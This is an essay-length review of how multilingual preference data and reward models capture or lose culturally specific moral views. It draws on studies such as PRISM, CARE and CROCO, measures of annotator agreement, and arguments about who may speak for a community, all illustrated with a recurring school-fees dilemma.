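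The researchers gave nine models 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 that they had adapted from a Chinese collection. Each model judged them in all four combinations of English and Chinese. Let Y(s, t) be the percentage of dilemmas in which a model blames the person telling the story, where s is the language of the story and t the language of the reasoning. With E for English and C for Chinese, the effect of the reasoning language is

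$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|Y(E,C) - Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) - Y(C,E)|\big).$$

The effect of the story's language is the average change in Y when only s changes. Across the nine models, changing the language of the reasoning moved Y by 7.2 percentage points on average, and changing the story's language moved it by 3.5.

"Reasoning" here means the text a model writes before its verdict, which may not match its internal computation. The researchers also told the models that they were, for instance, native Chinese speakers who think only in Chinese. Some of the effect may therefore come from the model playing its idea of a Chinese person rather than from the language.

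Reasoning in Chinese also did not clearly bring the models closer to Chinese judgments. When Li and colleagues used one language throughout, most models blamed the storyteller less often in Chinese than in English, although nearly all of them were already more lenient than people. On the Chinese dilemmas, the models blamed the storyteller 29.7 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent in the human answers. The 50 per cent figure is only a rough guide because it depends on how the researchers converted multiple-choice questions into verdicts.

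The finding matters for generative reward models such as mR3, which reason in words before they score an answer. Anugraha and colleagues found that this reasoning works best in English, partly by testing on pairs translated from English. A developer who has the model reason in English will get more reliable scores for maths and ordinary chat. On a moral question, however, a Chinese user could get the verdict that the model reaches in English, and M-RewardBench would count it as correct.

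### Knowing a view, using it and giving it weight

Pretraining could supply a community's view in more than one sense. A model might be able to describe or recognize the view, apply it when asked to, or give it weight by default when a user asks what to do.

Models score far above chance on CARB in all ten languages, which would be hard to explain if they had learned nothing about what people in those places think. This is fair evidence of knowledge, at least of views that many people have written about. The models' reliance on surface features suggests that this knowledge is often shallow. When people mostly pass on a view in conversation, in a language with little text online, a model may have nothing to learn from.

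Using a view is harder, and here the language makes a clear difference. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave models long dilemmas and asked whether an action was acceptable from the point of view of a described character. In one, a fire chief in Oregon thought that he and his crew could keep the wood from some trees they had cut down. The model had to judge whether punishing him was acceptable to a character who cares about ethics in public service but also about forgiving honest mistakes. The right answer is that it is neither clearly acceptable nor clearly wrong. A model adapted the dilemmas to other cultures, and native speakers corrected the results. In the Korean version, a company such as Naver could replace Amazon.

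Qwen3-8B averaged 68.6 out of 100 in English, Chinese and Spanish, but only 52.8 in Korean, Hindi and Malay. The prompt described the character's values, so the model only had to apply them, and it was worse at this in Korean, Hindi and Malay. Lee and colleagues then gave the model a list of ethical theories and strategies to choose from, and trained it on examples of its own reasoning that had led to the right answer. This raised its average in those three languages to 56.2 without any new human judgments. The models in this study were small, and a current model from a leading company would probably do better in every language.

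Default weight is the sense that matters most to the user, who asked for advice about her brother, not an account of her family's beliefs. The evidence for the reply to the sceptic is also weakest here. The explanations that Farid and colleagues examined relied on much the same kind of reason in five of six languages. Zhang, Milli and colleagues likewise found a narrow range of values in models' everyday answers unless they asked the models for variety. Neither study looked at reward models, but both fit the idea that a model can learn about a view without favouring it.

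A text can explain what a sister owes, but the annotators' choices have more influence on how far a chatbot is trained to follow that view when it advises a stranger. If the annotators misread the duty, more Akan or Hindi text in pretraining would make the reward model better at detecting the duty, and so better at penalizing it.

A developer could find out which of the three is missing. It could ask the language model to explain what the family means by "owes", then to choose between the duty answer and the plain one as the family would. It could then score both answers with the reward model, in English and in the family's language, without mentioning the family. If the explanation is accurate and the choice is right but the duty answer still scores lower, the language model underlying the reward model had probably learned enough about the family's view. Training on more text would not raise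 the score, and the developer would have to decide whose choices should determine it.

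## Asking the communities themselves

A developer who wants the user's own community to decide how the duty answer scores needs preferences from its members. Researchers have tried four ways to move beyond English speakers' choices: translating existing data, recruiting people around the world to work in English, asking native speakers to judge model-written answers in their own language, and asking native speakers to write some of the material themselves. The table shows how far each could help with the five reasons a view may be missing.

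| Why the view is missing | Translate existing data | Recruit worldwide, work in English | Native speakers judge model answers | Native speakers write prompts, answers and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the concept yet | No | A little, if people can comment | No | A little, because drafts preserve attempts |
| The annotators lack it | No | Yes, for views held by people fluent in English | Yes, if an answer contains it | Yes |
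| The annotators misread it | No | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Nobody asks about it | No | Yes, if people choose the topics | Only if the prompts cover it | Yes |
| Other annotators outvote its holders | No | If the developer fits groups separately | If the developer fits groups separately | If the developer fits groups separately |

### Translated choices

Translating preference data produces text in a new language without adding anyone's opinion. Even when a speaker of the new language takes part, their opinion may be about the wording rather than the content. *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) built preference data in several languages from English sentences that a machine had translated and a person had corrected. It treated the corrected version as the preferred answer and the machine's version as the rejected one. In one German pair, the machine had left the word "turncoat" in English,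 and the editor replaced it with *Verräter* ("traitor"). The editor's preference was about the German wording, so it doesn't show whether they thought the man deserved the name.

A developer may not need native annotators to improve a model's general quality. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) machine-translated 20,000 English prompts into six European languages and had a language model write 64 answers to each prompt in each language. A reward model trained only on English preferences scored the answers. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average, and trained the language model on these pairs. In comparisons scored by a judge model, the larger of the two models they trained beat its original version in all seven languages tested, with length-corrected win rates from 53.8 per cent in Danish to 58.4 per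 cent in Dutch.

The method works because preference training needs only a sensible ranking of answers within each language, which the English-trained reward model could usually provide. But if English-speaking annotators had trained the reward model to score the duty answer lower, it would do the same in Danish, even though no Danes had expressed a view.

### Seventy-five countries, one language

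For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) instead recruited 1,500 new participants, born in 75 countries, through the crowdworking platform Prolific. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. To keep a few countries from dominating, the researchers set up 33 separate national studies, alongside larger British and American samples matched to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity.

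The researchers asked each participant to have six conversations: two on any topic, two on something important to the participant, such as family or religion, and two on a topic that divides people in the participant's community. Participants wrote the opening message, rated up to four answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the model they had rated highest. The researchers gave them no guidelines about what makes an answer good.

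Letting participants write their own questions closes much of the gap in OpenAI's InstructGPT data, where hardly any prompts called for a moral judgment. A participant whose brother had asked for school fees could have asked about it in her own terms. The topics people chose varied with their background. For example, participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did, so a developer that let Americans pick the controversial topics would have given abortion too much weight. The slider also records how strongly someone feels, which a choice between two answers does not, although two people who feel equally strongly may give different scores, such as 80 and 60.

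Ratings also differed by region. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of this may be noise, because rankings based on random samples of 100 people varied considerably.

All participants had to be fluent in English, and 99 per cent of the text is in English. Participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38, so at least 37 countries of birth are represented only by people who had moved away. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. A woman who grew up in Kumasi and now lives in Leeds may know very well what obligations an Akan sister has, but she would have to discuss them in English, with models that the researchers had told to answer in 50 words or fewer. The researchers set this limit to reduce fatigue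 and to keep length from influencing the ratings, but it leaves little room to explain who has obligations to whom and whether those obligations ever end.

### Native speakers as judges

Annotators who work in their own language are less likely to misread an answer, but researchers have mostly asked them about the general quality of answers. For *INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025), native speakers prepared 522 prompts in Indonesian, some from scratch and some adapted from websites and teaching materials. The prompts cover ten categories, including maths, coding and translation. Five language models answered each prompt, then two groups of native speakers rated the answers for relevance and fluency and picked a favourite. An annotator's views on family duty might affect which answer she likes best, but she could disagree with an answer telling a sister that she owes nothing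 and still rate it relevant and fluent.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data have the same emphasis. Wang and colleagues collected 8,063 samples in languages other than English from annotators whom a translation company chose for their fluency. The prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users shared before April 2023, and the researchers filtered out content that might be unsafe, including anything with bias or stereotypes. They told the multilingual annotators to mark down answers in the wrong language, which is sensible but unrelated to morals.

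Annotators could also report that neither answer was valid, and if even one of them did, the researchers removed the whole sample. They probably meant to filter out broken answers, but the rule would also remove a question about school fees if an annotator rejected both answers because neither described the duty correctly.

### Questions from people far from home

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the family's case by concentrating on culture. Its dataset has 3,490 questions and about 31,700 rated answers in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. Most of the questions are about Chinese, Arab or Japanese culture, and 1,245 are about other cultures.

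Suitable questions were hard to find. The team, from Georgia Tech and Sony, began with Aya, a large collection of questions and answers written by speakers of many languages, and removed general questions, such as how many hearts an octopus has. That left 1,324 of 4,909 items in Chinese, 600 of 3,264 in Japanese and only 457 of 14,210 in Arabic. Text by native speakers can evidently contain very little about their culture. The team added 162 items from an Arabic collection and 171 that they translated by hand from four English collections.

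These sources had little on manners and everyday habits, so the team asked native speakers who had lived abroad to write more questions. They searched social media for phrases such as "culture shock" and "most surprised abroad", and used what they found to write roughly 650 new questions. One question in the dataset is whether it is appropriate in China to call older people by their first names.

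This was a good way to find things that people at home seldom write down. Native speakers immediately knew the answers to 96 per cent of the questions about Chinese social norms, but web searches usually answered them poorly. For questions about norms and everyday habits, searching in English worked better than searching in the local language, perhaps because outsiders are the ones who need to ask. The family's idea of what a sister owes may be equally hard to find in text if everyone at home takes it for granted. Someone who has moved abroad and watched her flatmates refuse their brothers money would be more likely to notice it.

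Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese native speakers selected the questions and rated nine models' answers from 1 to 10. Another four Chinese, one Arab and four Japanese speakers, who had not helped compile the questions, each rated the answers to 75 of them. Agreement was 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arabic and 0.92 for Japanese, on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

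### What the ratings taught the models

For each training question, Guo and colleagues paired the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one, and used the pairs to train four small models by direct preference optimization. They then tested the models on 150 new questions about each culture. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10 by comparing them with answers that people had written, and its scores closely tracked native speakers' ratings, with a correlation of 0.93. These are the average scores before and after training:

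| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

The researchers also trained the models on more general preference data. Two of these sets, UltraFeedback and OpenOrca, were machine translations from English, and their choices were not even human. GPT-4 had ranked the answers in UltraFeedback, while the OpenOrca pairs simply treat GPT-4's answer as better than a Llama model's. The third set was the Chinese and Japanese part of HelpSteer3. Gemma2-9B scored as follows:

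| Training data | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.49 | 5.33 | 5.09 |
| Translated UltraFeedback | 6.38 | 5.77 | – |
| Translated OpenOrca | 6.26 | 5.56 | 5.06 |
| HelpSteer3 | 6.13 | – | 4.97 |
| CARE | 6.90 | 5.85 | 5.28 |

CARE generally did best in all three languages, and in Chinese the general data made Gemma worse. Guo and colleagues stress that the general sets were three to 17 times larger, but this is true only of the translated sets in Arabic and Japanese. The Chinese ones were at most about a third larger than CARE's, and the HelpSteer3 sets were smaller. Llama did marginally better in Arabic with translated UltraFeedback than with CARE (3.88 against 3.87), and Mistral did better in Chinese with HelpSteer3 (3.69 against 3.61), but these gaps are too small to mean much with only 150 test questions.

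Comparing CARE with the other sets doesn't show whether native speakers' preferences are better than translated ones, because the sets differ in subject as well as in who made the choices, and CARE's training questions are much more like the test questions. The subject clearly matters a good deal. Llama's scores on local culture fell when the researchers trained it only on CARE's questions about foreign cultures, even though people from the same small team had rated those in the same language. To isolate the value of native judgment, someone would have to give the questions about Chinese customs to outsiders working from translations, train a second model on their choices and compare the two models.

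### When the model knows too little

Mistral-7B gained almost nothing in Chinese and Japanese. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training helps only if a model already has some basic knowledge of the culture. This is plausible because a few hundred pairs can show a model what kind of answer people prefer, but the test covers customs, places and proverbs that the pairs don't, so the model has to learn about those elsewhere.

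A low score before training doesn't always mean that a model will fail to improve. Llama's starting score in Chinese was 3.78, hardly better than Mistral's 3.53, yet it rose by 1.10 points, the largest gain in the experiment. Llama, unlike Mistral, may have contained more knowledge about China than its first answers showed.

A better test is to take one model and give it more knowledge. Other developers had trained versions of these models further on Japanese text. For Mistral, this raised the Japanese score from 2.34 to 3.41, and CARE's preferences, which had added only 0.01 to the original model's score, then added 0.40. For Llama, the Japanese text added about three points and the preferences another 0.32. The preferences did not help Llama or Gemma more after the extra text than before it, so Mistral is the only one of the three in which added knowledge seems to have made the preferences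 more effective. For all three models, the text raised the score far more than the preferences did.

This matters for communities with little text online. Developers could find plenty of Japanese text for Mistral, but far less is available in Javanese. A developer could hire excellent Javanese annotators, collect thousands of careful choices, and still see as little improvement as Mistral first showed in Japanese. Current models contain much more knowledge than these four did, but they still need a source of information about each community.

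Moral ideas might require less background knowledge than names and proverbs do. After training on the Chinese data, Mistral's score for social norms rose from 3.93 to 4.53, while its score for cultural entities, such as the origin of a rice wine, fell from 3.03 to 2.43. Each score rests on only 30 questions, so this is weak evidence. If moral ideas do require less knowledge, a model could learn from preference data to treat a sister's duty seriously in its answers, even when it knows little about the community's history.

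### What high agreement shows

The annotators' agreement is impressive, but it depends on which answers they had to rate. Guo and colleagues and Wiyono and colleagues both use Krippendorff's alpha, which is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where D_o is how much annotators disagree about the same answer, and D_e is how much any two ratings in the data differ. For numerical ratings, researchers usually take the average squared difference. Suppose two annotators always differ by one point, so D_o is 1. If the answers range from terrible to excellent, D_e might be 12, and α is about 0.92. If all the answers are fairly good, D_e might be 2, and α is only 0.5. The annotators disagree by exactly as much in both cases.

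CARE's nine models ranged from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, so annotators could reach high agreement mainly by telling good answers from bad ones, even if they disagreed about the best two, where a difference in values would be most likely to appear. The Indonesian annotators' agreement on relevance was even higher, at 0.965, but people's moral views should have little effect on their judgments of relevance. Wang and colleagues report 0.857 on a similar measure for the multilingual HelpSteer3 data, and credit part of the high agreement across their dataset to removing outliers and disputed samples.

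The instructions for CARE also encouraged agreement among annotators. Guo and colleagues describe the ratings as showing how well an answer meets native speakers' cultural expectations, but the on-screen instructions were narrower. They told annotators to consider accuracy, relevance and detail, to rely on a reference answer, and to rate any answer containing wrong information below 6. Annotators who rely on the same reference answer should agree, even if they would have disagreed without it.

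The researchers also deliberately left out highly controversial questions, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified. They wanted questions on which each group broadly agrees so they could compare training methods reliably, and they direct readers interested in disagreement to datasets such as PRISM. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it means that CARE mostly measures knowledge of a culture. Even a question about opinions, such as whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, has a neutral reference answer explaining that some do and many don't. In this style, the school-fees question would become "Do people in this community expect a sister to help?", which a model could answer perfectly while still advising the user to feel no guilt.

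### Who did the judging

The Chinese and Arab annotators were international students, and the Japanese ones were graduates who had lived abroad. Arabic has several hundred million speakers in more than twenty countries, but only two people chose the Arabic questions and rated the answers, and a third checked a sample. Their agreement may reflect the views of Arabs in general, or only those of young, educated Arabs who study abroad. Wiyono and colleagues raise the same worry about their own annotators, who were few and came from a narrow range of backgrounds.

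Living abroad helps people notice what others at home take for granted, so students may be better than their grandparents at finding questions, though not obviously better at answering them. An aunt who has paid three nephews' fees knows things about the duty that a student of 20 has only heard about. A developer could let the student propose questions and the aunt judge the answers, then compare her ratings with other students' ratings. If she disagreed with the students much more than they disagreed with each other, their agreement would have come partly from their shared background.

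Native annotators also work with categories that someone else chose. In their guidelines, Guo and colleagues sort every question into one of five types and settle some disputes in advance. For instance, they state that *laowai*, a Chinese word for a foreigner, is not derogatory, although they acknowledge that some people think it is. Models often wrongly call the word disrespectful, and a native speaker can correct this. But an annotator who found the word insulting would have to go against the guidelines to record that.

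People like these may not represent their communities, but even annotators whom a whole community trusted could only choose among answers that language models had written.

### Letting annotators write

Training a model directly on answers that people from the community wrote did not work well in CARE. Training Gemma to imitate these answers barely changed its Chinese score, from 6.49 to 6.44, and lowered its Japanese score from 5.09 to 3.49. Imitating a general set of answers lowered the Japanese score by about as much, so the problem is probably this kind of training rather than what the annotators wrote.

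A more general difficulty may be that preference training seems to work best on a model's own answers, which are the least likely to contain an idea the model lacks. In the CROCO experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that preference training helped less when the answers came from another model, and that imitating translated answers lowered scores in nearly every case.

Editing could reduce this conflict. Pokharel and colleagues used corrected text only to improve translation, but annotators could correct advice in the same way. Suppose a model writes, "Once you have paid this year's fees, you have done your part," and the user's aunt changes only that sentence, to "Paying this year's fees does not end what you owe the children, but your uncles should share it." The developer now has a pair of answers that differ on the duty but hardly at all in length or tone, and the preferred one expresses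 the family's idea. Since most of the wording is still the model's, the pair may also suit preference training better than an answer written from scratch. The edited answer would also keep the model's polish, which matters because Wu and Piper found that readers preferred GPT-4o's story morals to those of people from their own group.

None of these studies tried this with moral views, and it could fail for ordinary reasons. A busy annotator may correct the grammar and leave the advice alone. In one German example from Pokharel and colleagues, the corrected sentence is identical to the machine's, so the pair records no preference. A model's draft can also frame the problem so firmly that the editor only adjusts the details. It would be safer to ask the aunt for a few sentences of her own advice before she sees the draft. Other people from the community could then compare the edited answer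 with the original, without knowing which was which, to show whether she had expressed a shared view or only her own.

Written reasons are easier to collect, and they can reveal an idea that none of the model's answers contain. After each conversation, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to describe an ideal exchange and what, if anything, was missing. The replies averaged 29 words, which is enough for someone to write that the model talks as though she could finish paying her brother back. Before the conversations, participants had also described their values and written their own principles for how a model should behave. A person who does not yet have a word for what bothers her can at least try to describe it in a phrase that is kept in the data.

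A reward model trained only on ratings doesn't use any of this, so someone has to read it. The researchers report that honesty, hard work and empathy were common themes in participants' descriptions of their values. Summaries like this tend to capture what many people say in similar words. A developer who sorted the comments by theme would probably put the comment about never finishing paying under "family", along with comments from people who think a sister's duty ends when the bill is paid.

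The developer could avoid this by asking the person who wrote the comment about a few cases, such as whether her brother could release her from the duty. Her answers could become new prompts and a paragraph in the annotators' guidelines, and she should check that paragraph before anyone uses it. She should also be able to write in her own language. Kirk and colleagues' instructions were in English, and so were the explanations in HelpSteer3 and Community Alignment. If the duty has a name that English lacks, the name would have appeared in those explanations.

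## Who may speak for a community

Suppose the user's aunt has corrected the model's advice about the school fees and approved a guideline explaining the duty. The developer now has a good record of what she thinks a sister owes. Whether she can choose on behalf of everyone else who holds that view depends on how the developer plans to use her choices.

Coyne describes three roles annotators can have. In the *extension* role, they apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. In the *evidence* role, they help the designers learn about the world or about what a community believes. In the *authority* role, they decide how the model should behave. The designers then have a reason to comply because of who the annotators are, even if they think the annotators chose badly.

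### Whether a perfect outsider would do

If an anthropologist outside the family's community could predict without error how its members would choose between any two answers, and how many of them would disagree, could a developer hire her instead of them?

Her knowledge of the community's views is mostly irrelevant to extension, because the designers want annotators who choose as the designers would, and can overrule anyone who doesn't. It would matter only if the designers aimed to follow the community's views. Coyne allows for this case, in which the annotators are in effect supplying evidence.

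A person who can accurately report what a community's members would choose provides evidence about their views as good as the members' own. If 88 per cent of them would pick the duty answer over the plain one, she reports 88 per cent, and a reward model fitted to her report is the same as one fitted to their choices. Such a person is hard to find, though, because the developer could establish her reliability only by asking the members, and would have to ask again whenever their views might have changed.

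Evidence about what a sister really owes is different, because the community could be wrong about it. The designers would then need people well placed to judge. Coyne draws here on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. Often only people in a particular situation can foresee how a decision will harm them.

Even perfect prediction of a community's choices wouldn't give a market researcher or an anthropologist the authority to make them. Members can change their minds after hearing each other, settle a question on which nobody had a view, or decline to answer. An outsider might foresee all of this, but only the members can make these decisions.

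Belonging to a community isn't enough to give someone authority to speak for it either. According to Coyne, being an annotator doesn't by itself give one person any authority. A group of annotators can acquire some if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to be bound by its choices. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". The aunt alone is therefore a good source of evidence but has little authority.

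Coyne writes about the general population, not language communities, so he leaves open whom the group should represent. A fair sample of all a chatbot's users might include nobody from the family's community and could still vote that sisters owe nothing. A sample drawn from the community has a better claim to decide what the chatbot tells the community's members, but a weaker claim to decide what it tells everyone else, since other users had no part in choosing the sample.

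### What each role requires

The role affects whom a developer should hire, what to ask them, and what to do when they disagree. The table applies Coyne's recommendations to the school-fees case.

| Decision | Extension | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to choose | People who judge as the designers do | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random or representative sample |
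| What to ask | Which answer fits company policy? | Would most people in your community say she owes the money? | Should the model tell her that she owes the money? |
| What disagreement means | Probably an error | Often a real division of opinion | A dispute to settle fairly |
| How to pool | A majority usually suffices | Keep the share on each side | Whatever procedure is fair |

Changing the question can change an honest person's answer. The aunt might say that most people she knows think the sister owes the money, but that a company's chatbot has no business telling her so.

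Developers often don't make clear which question they are asking. OpenAI's researchers chose InstructGPT's annotators partly for agreeing with them, which suits extension. But they told the annotators to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without explaining whose idea of harm to use. Coyne warns that, given such instructions, one annotator may follow what she takes to be company policy, another her own conscience and a third her neighbours' standards. The reward model then learns from all three as if they had answered the same question.

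Coyne places a 2022 Anthropic project closer to the evidence role. Anthropic let its annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't select them for agreement. It also discussed hard cases with them in a shared chat channel. Coyne thinks this diluted their independent judgment, though it may have been necessary in practice.

A more serious problem arises when a company presents its annotators as representatives but keeps the power to remove or overrule them. Coyne argues that the annotators may then appear to share the blame for harmful answers, although the company has kept most of the control. If a developer announced that "the community" had approved the answer about school fees, users could reasonably ask whether the community could have rejected it.

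Even an honest vote may treat a small group unfairly. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept majority rule when those who lose on one issue can win on others. If one annotator in ten shares the family's view and a developer pools everyone's choices, that view can lose on every question about family duty. The developer might give the group's choices more weight on those questions, or model them separately.

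### How an agreement check can remove a view

Suppose five annotators each compare the same 40 pairs of answers. Twenty pairs concern ordinary matters such as recipes and spelling, and all five agree on every one. The other 20 concern duties between relatives. Four of the annotators read the duty as pressure on the user and always pick the plain answer. The fifth shares the family's view and always picks the duty answer.

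The developer measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, the measure that the CARE team used. Five people can form ten pairs, and on each question about relatives, four of those pairs disagree. The rate of disagreement is therefore 0.4 on half the questions and zero on the rest, so the average is 0.2. If the developer shuffled the order of the answers, so that annotators picked the first and the second equally often, any two choices in the data would differ about half the time. So

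$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.6.$$

Zaghouani (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs*, gives the standard thresholds as 0.67 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for firm ones. The data meet neither threshold, so the developer looks for the cause and finds that the fifth annotator matched the majority on only 20 of the 40 pairs, or 50 per cent. When OpenAI screened annotators for InstructGPT, it used a flexible cut-off of 75 per cent agreement with its own researchers. A similar rule would remove the fifth annotator, which would raise alpha to 1 and leave no choices in favour of the duty answer in the data.

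A careless annotator would have disagreed about the recipes too. The developer could have noticed that all her disagreements concerned one subject, or shown her some of the pairs again to see whether she chose consistently. But the usual checks aren't designed to detect this. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024), in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, point out that many quality-control methods, such as planting test questions or combining repeated judgments, assume a single true answer.

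Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, propose measuring a model's error separately for each annotator and reporting the largest error as well as the average, which would have flagged the problem. A reward model that had learned the majority's choices would predict four of the annotators' choices without error and get the fifth's wrong half the time. Its average error would be 10 per cent, but its largest would be 50 per cent.

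This works only if the developer knows who made each choice, and Gowaikar and colleagues list several prominent datasets that don't record it, including Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The fifth annotator's choices must also still be in the data. Without them, the largest error is zero and the model looks perfectly fair. Gowaikar and colleagues tested their measures on preferences about generated images, Montreal street scenes and jokes, and found that models did predict some people better than others, but they didn't test moral views.

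Coyne advises developers never to use agreement checks when annotators supply evidence about a community's views or exercise authority. This advice is right when each annotator gives her own opinion, because a divided community should produce divided answers. It seems too strong when annotators report what most people around them think. If two of them disagree, either at least one is wrong or they have different communities in mind, and the developer would want to know either way.

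### Communities that disagree with themselves

A critic could object that developers can't consult "the community" because no such thing exists. Sharing a language doesn't make people one community. Students in Hong Kong and Beijing gave different examples of what is *bu daode*, although both groups answered in Chinese. People also disagree within a single family. The user who is saving for a flat asked a chatbot what to do, which suggests that she hasn't simply accepted her aunt's view. If the developer treats the aunt's view as the community's, it takes the aunt's side in a family argument.

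Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, agree that cultures take shape through debate and don't have fixed opinions. They propose letting dissenters split off. In one of their examples, bankers who dislike how a model portrays bankers form a group called "bankers for Bitcoin" and train their own version. This could work for video game characters, where nobody needs the two groups to agree, but it works badly for duties, because the people a duty connects may disagree about it. If sisters had one model and brothers another, each group could get the answer it preferred, but they would still have to agree on who pays.

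A better reply is that a community's views can be worth recording even when its members disagree. The developer could ask people who have paid a relative's fees, people whose fees a relative paid, and people who refused. It might learn that most older people think a sister can never finish paying, while many younger women think she can. The user would learn more from that than from either opinion alone. If the developer wanted the group to exercise authority, the group would also need a fair procedure for reaching decisions, as any legislature does.

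It also matters who is in the group. Zhang and Lu, in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, criticize proposals that treat categories such as "Indigenous communities" as if each had a stable set of preferences. They note that a highly paid technology worker in a city and a content moderator in insecure work may experience AI very differently, even though they live in the same country. Native-language annotators can easily come from the better-off group, as CARE's few internationally educated annotators probably did.

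An educated minority can still supply good evidence if its members know what other people think, and a developer can test this by comparing their reports with answers from a wider sample. But they have a poor claim to authority, because nobody chose them and they don't resemble the people they would be deciding for.

Zhang and Lu would give more say to the people most at risk from AI systems, including content moderators and speakers of marginalized languages. That seems right for decisions about those risks. They cite a report that contractors in Kenya earned less than two dollars an hour for reviewing disturbing material, and those contractors should clearly have a say in how companies organize such work. But bearing that risk doesn't make someone an authority on what a sister owes. The sisters who pay and the children who may have to leave school have the most at stake in that question.

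Hiring poorer people as annotators wouldn't be enough by itself. Peter and Devlin cite studies which found that annotators under heavy workloads and strict quality requirements tend to put what they think the client expects ahead of their own views. A developer could hire the right annotator and still collect answers that reflect its own opinions, because she can't afford to have her work rejected. It would need to pay her whether or not her answers matched anyone else's, and tell her so before she started.

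### Harmful customs and universal claims

Letting communities decide could also strengthen views that harm some of their members. Suppose that in the user's community daughters pay for their brothers' children, but sons never pay for their sisters' children. A model that follows the community's majority would repeat this rule to every daughter who asked. Peter and Devlin acknowledge the danger of a naive relativism in which people defend oppression as a cultural value, and they suggest that companies may have to moderate what community-trained models produce. Moderation would return to companies some of the control that Peter and Devlin wanted to give communities.

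The three roles help somewhat. A developer can accurately record that a community expects daughters to pay, without training its model to recommend that they do. It can also limit what a panel may decide, and Coyne doesn't think annotators' authority has to be unlimited. But even an accurate record may leave out the daughters' objections. If they fear what their relatives would say, they may tell a researcher they are happy to pay. The developer should therefore ask them in private and analyse their answers separately, since people who benefit from a custom are a poor source of evidence about whether it harms the people it burdens.

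A universalist would go further and say that some questions aren't for communities to decide at all. If it is wrong to take a girl out of school so that her wages can pay for her brother's education, it is wrong wherever she lives, and no panel could make it right, however fairly the developer chose its members. This is a serious objection to any theory on which a community's approval is enough, and most people who campaign against a custom in their own community rely on something like it.

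But the objection doesn't favour English-speaking annotators. If there is one correct answer about what siblings owe each other, the user's family may have found it, and the annotators who tell her to feel no guilt may be wrong. A universalist therefore has good reason to ask communities that have thought about the duty and lived with it for generations.

The family may well be universalist too. The aunt probably believes that sisters everywhere owe this help, not only sisters in her culture. A chatbot that tells the user "in your community, people feel that sisters should help" turns her moral claim into a report about local custom. The developer may have meant to be respectful, but this misrepresents her view.

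The case for pluralism is strongest where several arrangements are decent and none is clearly required. Arzberger and colleagues note that people can hold the same value and give it equal importance, yet interpret it differently. Fairness can mean doing most for whoever is worst off, or it can mean treating like cases alike. The first interpretation might favour paying the fees, because the children stand to lose most, and the second might favour sharing the cost equally among all the brothers and sisters. It is hard to see what further fact would show that a family was wrong to live by either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in LLMs* claims in its 2025 abstract that pluralism has epistemic as well as ethical advantages.

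These positions conflict less than they seem to. A pluralist can accept that some customs are intolerable, and a universalist can accept that universal principles leave a family free to arrange many things as it likes. They will disagree about which customs to tolerate. Coyne proposes separate procedures for different kinds of question, so that annotators might supply evidence about what is offensive and exercise authority over political controversies. He admits that when the results conflict, someone has to decide which counts for more, and that this decision also calls for extension, evidence or authority. Developers currently tend to make this decision themselves.

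Even a universalist who is certain what the sister owes has to ask who should decide what a chatbot tells her. Coyne thinks the public should have a say in whether a model answers questions about who won the 2020 American presidential election, even though there is a fact about who won. Similarly, a company that knew the truth about duties between siblings might need some permission to teach it to millions of families.

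### Communities that refuse

This assumes that the community wants to take part. Its members may not want a company to collect their moral concepts, perhaps because they expect it to profit from the concepts or use them out of context. Peter and Devlin describe a Māori community that built and licensed its own data, which let it decide who could use the data and on what terms.

Prediction also can't replace authority when a community refuses to take part. If the anthropologist could reconstruct the family's view from novels and court records, the developer would have its evidence without asking anyone. If the community then refused to take part, her forecast would be just as accurate, but using it would override the one decision the community had clearly made. A developer that ignored a concept the community had offered would risk what Dotson calls contributory injustice, but leaving out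 a concept the community had chosen to withhold is not the same wrong.

But someone has to refuse on the community's behalf, which raises the same problem of authority. A council of elders might say no while younger members want a chatbot that understands them. Refusal also disadvantages the user, who will get an answer about the school fees whether or not her community contributed to it. A developer could reduce that disadvantage by designing the model to prompt her for what her family expects and why, instead of relying on a guess. She could then decide how much to explain.

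### What researchers have tried and what they propose

Arzberger and colleagues (2024) propose *situated annotation*, in which developers record an annotator's values and circumstances along with her choice, and later ask users for the same information. In their example, an annotator under acute stress prefers a sympathetic answer to a practical one. Because nobody recorded that she was stressed, the reward model learns to favour sympathy everywhere. In the school fees case, a developer might record that an annotator is an eldest daughter who has supported two brothers.

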